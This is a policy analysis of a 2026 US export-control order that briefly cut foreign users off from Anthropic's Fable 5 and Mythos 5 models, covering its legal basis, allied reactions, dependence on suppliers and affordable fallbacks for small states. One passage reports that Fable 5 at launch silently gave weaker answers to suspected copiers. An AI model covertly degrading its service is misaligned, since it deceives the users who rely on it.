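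Accounts of the episode differ on some dates. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is Losing the AI Credibility War—to Itself* dates the ban to 13 June, which is one day too late. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes the two letters as a week apart but gives dates two weeks apart. The German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity* dates the return of Mythos 5 to 30 June, four days after the government approved it for American organisations. The controls lasted 18 days.

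### The legal basis and the position in late 2026

Commerce used an "is informed" letter, which tells a single company that it needs an export licence and takes effect without public rulemaking. Commerce cited the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, and a separate regulation on exports that might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown, a law firm, finds no precedent for using these powers to require a licence for every foreigner, whatever their country or purpose.

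It is also unclear whether using a model from abroad counts as an export, since the user receives answers but not the model's weights. In 2009, 2011 and 2014 the US Commerce Department advised that remote use of cloud software was not an export. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend the law to remote access, which suggests its members thought the law did not already cover it.

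Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* considers Commerce's likely reply, that a foreign company could copy much of the model by training its own on the answers. The essay compares this to compiled software, which an expert can turn back into source code with a lot of work. The regulations still don't treat giving a compiled program to a foreigner in the United States as an export. Rozenshtein finds the government's position more plausible, because some of a model's answers might count as controlled technology if they help someone build a cyber weapon.

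Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June, and Commerce lifted the controls a week later. Even a strong legal case would have done little to help an ally, because Anthropic complied within hours and courts rarely decide such questions in 18 days.

The US government can still do the same again. An executive order of 2 June 2026 set up a voluntary arrangement for developers to give federal agencies up to 30 days' early access to new models. Later that month, at the government's request, OpenAI initially released its Sol model only to a small group of partners. The Economist, in *America should not imprison frontier AI*, thought the administration had in effect compelled the limited release. Rozenshtein wanted Congress to set standards and a process for such decisions, but Congress had not passed a law to do this by early December.

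Allied agencies such as ENISA and Poland's response team were using American models for defence that autumn. Losing Mythos 5 again would now hurt them less, because anyone can download a Chinese model that performs about as well. An order cutting off access to a newer model, such as GPT-6.2 Astra, could leave them without an equivalent for months.

### How experts and allies reacted

American security experts objected first. On 14 June Alex Stamos, the former Facebook security chief, and more than 100 others published an open letter to Lutnick and the national cyber director. SC Media's *100-plus cyber leaders, experts urge feds not to block Fable access* reports that they argued the bypass allowed only a security review of code, which they did not regard as an offensive capability. By 16 June the letter had more than 125 signatories, including the cryptographer Bruce Schneier and a former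 NSA AI officer, according to Nusca (2026), in *U.S. cybersecurity leaders to White House*. The signatories wrote that the order had taken the best models from defenders while Chinese developers were only months behind.

Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, called the order "baffling". Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook* explains that the administration had been willing to loosen controls on advanced chip sales to China, yet denied the models to close allies.

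The G7 leaders met in Evian, France, from 15 to 17 June. President Emmanuel Macron called it a "good thing" that American officials saw the dangers of frontier models but described their response as "strictly nationalist" (Newsday, 2026). He promised more money for French AI in case cooperation failed. *At G7, Macron says he expects progress on broadening access* (Stargardter, 2026) reports that he also appealed to American self-interest, saying that nobody would buy American AI that might stop working at any moment.

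G7 leaders discussed a "trusted partners" scheme to let some foreign states or companies use the restricted models. Members would have to accept conditions of use and oversight that satisfied the United States, according to Al Majalla's *The G7 grapples with the politics of AI access* (2026).

NATO's leaders met in Ankara on 7 and 8 July, a week after the controls ended. *US control of frontier AI looms over NATO summit* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that control over access gave President Trump unusual leverage over the other members. Estonia's cyber ambassador, Helen Popp, argued before the summit that allies could use any capability their adversaries had, provided they moved first. But Stanciuc expected the official programme to barely mention the subject. One reason may be that European members wanted above all to avoid a public argument with the United States, as ICDS's *NATO After Ankara*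 (2026) describes, and a dispute about the terms of access would have been hard to raise quietly.

Some Europeans thought the reaction went too far. IAPP's *The Anthropic episode* argues that the order was a contested response to a security problem, not a kill switch aimed at Europe, and that it removed two models rather than Anthropic's whole service. American customers lost Fable 5 too. But the government began restoring access on 26 June with American organisations, and an ally planning its defences has to allow for that order of priority, whatever the motive.

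### Why recipients discount a service that can be switched off

In 2019, the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman published a theory that explains the leverage. States at the hubs of global networks, such as the one that carries messages between banks, can cut others off (the chokepoint effect) or watch what passes through (the panopticon effect). Woodward and Rogoyski apply the theory to AI, where the hub is a handful of American products.

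The panopticon effect, in which a supplier learns sensitive information about its users, can occur without any loss of access. Anthropic keeps data from Fable 5 users for 30 days so that it can investigate misuse, and that data would include any flaws a ministry had found in its own code. A developer can also weaken a service without telling users, as Anthropic did at Fable 5's launch, when the model gave weaker answers to people suspected of copying it. Anthropic apologised on 11 June and made the restriction visible. The Council on Foreign Relations argues that allies will not adopt models that a company can quietly weaken or a government can remove without warning.

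Satellite navigation is an example of how allies respond to such a risk. The United States deliberately degraded the civilian GPS signal until 2000, and afterwards kept the ability to deny the service in a crisis. Europe built its own system, Galileo, despite decades of alliance with Washington, while Russia revived GLONASS and China built BeiDou. Together these systems cost tens of billions of dollars, though they also made navigation more reliable, because ordinary phones now use several at once. Woodward and Rogoyski conclude that assurances from the state in control are never fully credible, even to its friends. They advise producer states to learn from Galileo if they want to avoid a wasteful scramble for sovereign AI.

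A satellite navigation system stays useful for decades, while a frontier AI model falls behind within months. Few allies could afford to keep building rivals to the best American model, but slightly weaker open-weight models are free to download. Allies are therefore more likely to adopt those models as a fallback than to build an equivalent of Galileo.

Whether a fallback is worth its price depends on how often the ally will need it. Let f be the yearly value of the fallback if the ally had to rely on it all year, k its yearly cost and q the chance that the donor's service is off when the ally needs it. The fallback pays for itself if

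q × f > k

Fable 5 was unavailable for 19 days, about 5 per cent of a year. If an ally expects the same every year, so that q is 5 per cent, and f is 6, it should pay no more than about 0.3 a year for a fallback. But a producer state is most likely to restrict a model during a cyber crisis, when its allies most need it, much as India restricted vaccine exports when infections surged. If q is 30 per cent in such periods, the fallback is worth up to 1.8.

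A fallback also weakens the donor's leverage, even if the ally never uses it. If the donor's model is worth 10 a year to the ally, then without a fallback the ally would accept conditions that reduce this benefit by up to 10 to keep access. With a fallback worth 6, it would accept a reduction of only up to 4. The United Arab Emirates, for example, accepted limits on its cooperation with China as part of an AI partnership with the United States. For a poor ally with no alternative, such conditions could be much harder to refuse.

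Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) warns that countries worried about American restrictions may turn to Chinese models, which are cheap to adapt to local languages and needs. They would still depend on a producer state. Compliance Week (2026) notes that China has had rules on releasing models since 2023 and would need to add little to them to restrict exports. China could withhold future models, but it could not take back weights that an ally had already downloaded.

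### Why donors want to keep the power to withdraw

A donor that can withdraw a tool can share it with allies that it would otherwise have to refuse, often the poorly staffed ones. The previous section's calculation assumed that attackers kept a leaked tool. On that assumption, an ally with a 1 per cent yearly risk of leaking the tool had to prevent damage equal to about 40 per cent of its own share of a leak's worldwide damage before sharing was worthwhile. If the donor can close the stolen account after two weeks, the figure falls to about 7 per cent. For an ally with a 5 per cent yearly risk, it falls from more than 200 per cent to about 36 per cent.

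The power to withdraw access also lets a donor enforce conditions. A donor that requires two-factor authentication can suspend a ministry that ignores the rule and restore its access a week later. It cannot do this to an ally that already has the model weights.

Closing individual accounts provides nearly all of this benefit. The June order shut out every foreign user, including those who had done nothing wrong. A general shutdown might be justified if somebody found a bypass that unlocked all of a model's dangerous abilities, because closing accounts one by one would then be too slow. Anthropic says nobody had found one for Fable 5. The order also covered Mythos 5, whose vetted users already had a version with fewer safeguards and so gained little from a way around Fable 5's safeguards.

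Allies could therefore accept that a donor may suspend any user for misuse, and ask for limits only on general withdrawals.

### What each proposal would guarantee

On 3 June, nine days before the Commerce letter, Chatham House said middle powers could either align with the United States or China in exchange for access, or bargain together. It warned that alignment would not guarantee access to the best models in a crisis. Australia, Britain and Canada, among the closest US allies, lost access along with everyone else.

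The most direct remedy is a promise from the producer state. Woodward and Rogoyski suggest that allies negotiate published criteria for restrictions, advance consultation, exemptions for allies, and remedies if the producer breaks its word. Of these, an exemption would have helped most in June, because it would have kept national cyber agencies and hospitals connected while the public lost access. Developers can write notice periods into their contracts, but they cannot honour them if a government order overrides them.

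Such promises depend on the government that makes them. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued a rule that put 18 close allies in a favoured tier for AI exports. The tier left out many of the 31 NATO members besides the United States, and the Trump administration scrapped the rule four months later. A treaty would be harder to abandon, but negotiating one would take much longer than a model takes to become obsolete.

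Hosting a model in the recipient's country gives limited protection. If an American developer runs its model in an Estonian data centre, Estonia's data can stay in the country, which reduces the panopticon effect. But the June letter bound Anthropic wherever its users were, and customers who used the models through large cloud platforms lost access at the same time. Local hosting prevents a shutdown only if the recipient holds the weights and may lawfully keep using them, and no developer is likely to hand over the weights of its newest closed model.

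A supplier cannot withdraw an open-weight model that a state has already stored. Woodward and Rogoyski advise states to store the weights themselves and practise switching to them, since a government could close the website or cloud service that distributes a model. In July 2026, after reports that the United States might restrict Chinese open-weight models, an association of 179 technology founders and companies asked the government not to penalise American firms for running them at home. Microsoft, Nvidia, Meta and others argued that defenders need models as capable as those attackers use.

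Allies that pooled their AI capability regionally would share the cost of the computing hardware. The EU plans four or five "gigafactories" of about 100,000 AI chips each, although it will have to import the chips. Members would need rules on who gets access first in a crisis, or the largest contributors would probably serve their own ministries before anyone else's.

The other proposals are mainly about procedure. The European Commission's action plan of July 2026 promises criteria for choosing European users and may lead to joint purchases. Neither measure would have helped in June, when Anthropic was willing to serve European users but the US government would not let it. The German Marshall Fund article proposes a transatlantic working group to settle disputes over AI export controls, built on a planned US-EU agreement to recognise each other's cybersecurity rules. The group would give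 the EU a place to object, but the EU would have time to object only if the US promised advance notice. In June, Anthropic itself had only 90 minutes' notice.

The same article argues for a coalition of states that control essential parts of the AI supply chain, with common rules on access, safety and export controls. Existing export-control groups decide by consensus and update their lists too slowly for AI. The Netherlands makes the most advanced chipmaking machines, and Germany, Japan and South Korea supply other important parts. The coalition is the only proposal that would give some recipients something to withhold in return, which would make an American promise more credible. A state with no chip industry, such as Albania, would benefit only if the members extended the rules to it.

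| Proposal | What it would guarantee | Who would benefit | Cost to a small state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negotiated guarantees | Notice, consultation and an exemption for defenders, if the producer keeps its word | States that sign | Little money, but bargaining power that few have alone |
| Hosting on the recipient's soil | Local control of data, and continuity only if the recipient holds the weights | States with data centres | Tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars |
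| Retained open-weight models | A weaker tool that no government can switch off | Any state with machines and staff | A few million dollars at the smallest scale, plus salaries |
| Pooled regional capability | A share of common machines | Members of the pool | A fraction of the full price |
| EU action plan | Clearer criteria and perhaps joint purchases | EU members | Little |
| Transatlantic working group | A place to settle disputes | The EU and the United States | Little |
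| Coalition with common rules | Agreed access, backed by members' own leverage | Mainly states with a chip industry | Little money, but most lack the industry |

### What small states could afford

Open-weight models cost less to run than the debate about sovereignty suggests. Moonshot, the Chinese developer of Kimi K3, recommends at least 64 specialised chips to run it. Woodward and Rogoyski's price for a large cluster works out at $30,000 to $50,000 a chip, so 64 would cost roughly $2 million to $3 million. Small orders would cost more per chip, and one such system could serve only a limited number of users. Costa Rica lost an estimated $30 million a day during the 2022 ransomware attacks, so even several of these systems would cost less than the losses they prevented if they shortened a similar attack by a day.

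Staff would be harder to find. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that testing models and training people to run them costs tens of millions of dollars a year, which is too much for many small states. Ten states splitting a $20 million programme would pay $2 million each, and could share the machines and a set of tested models. They could also negotiate together, which would help states that cannot send their own delegations to Washington or to Anthropic.

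A state without specialists should still spend on basic defences before it buys machines to run a model. These defences also reduce its exposure to a shutdown, because a donor can stop sending new patches but cannot remove those already installed.
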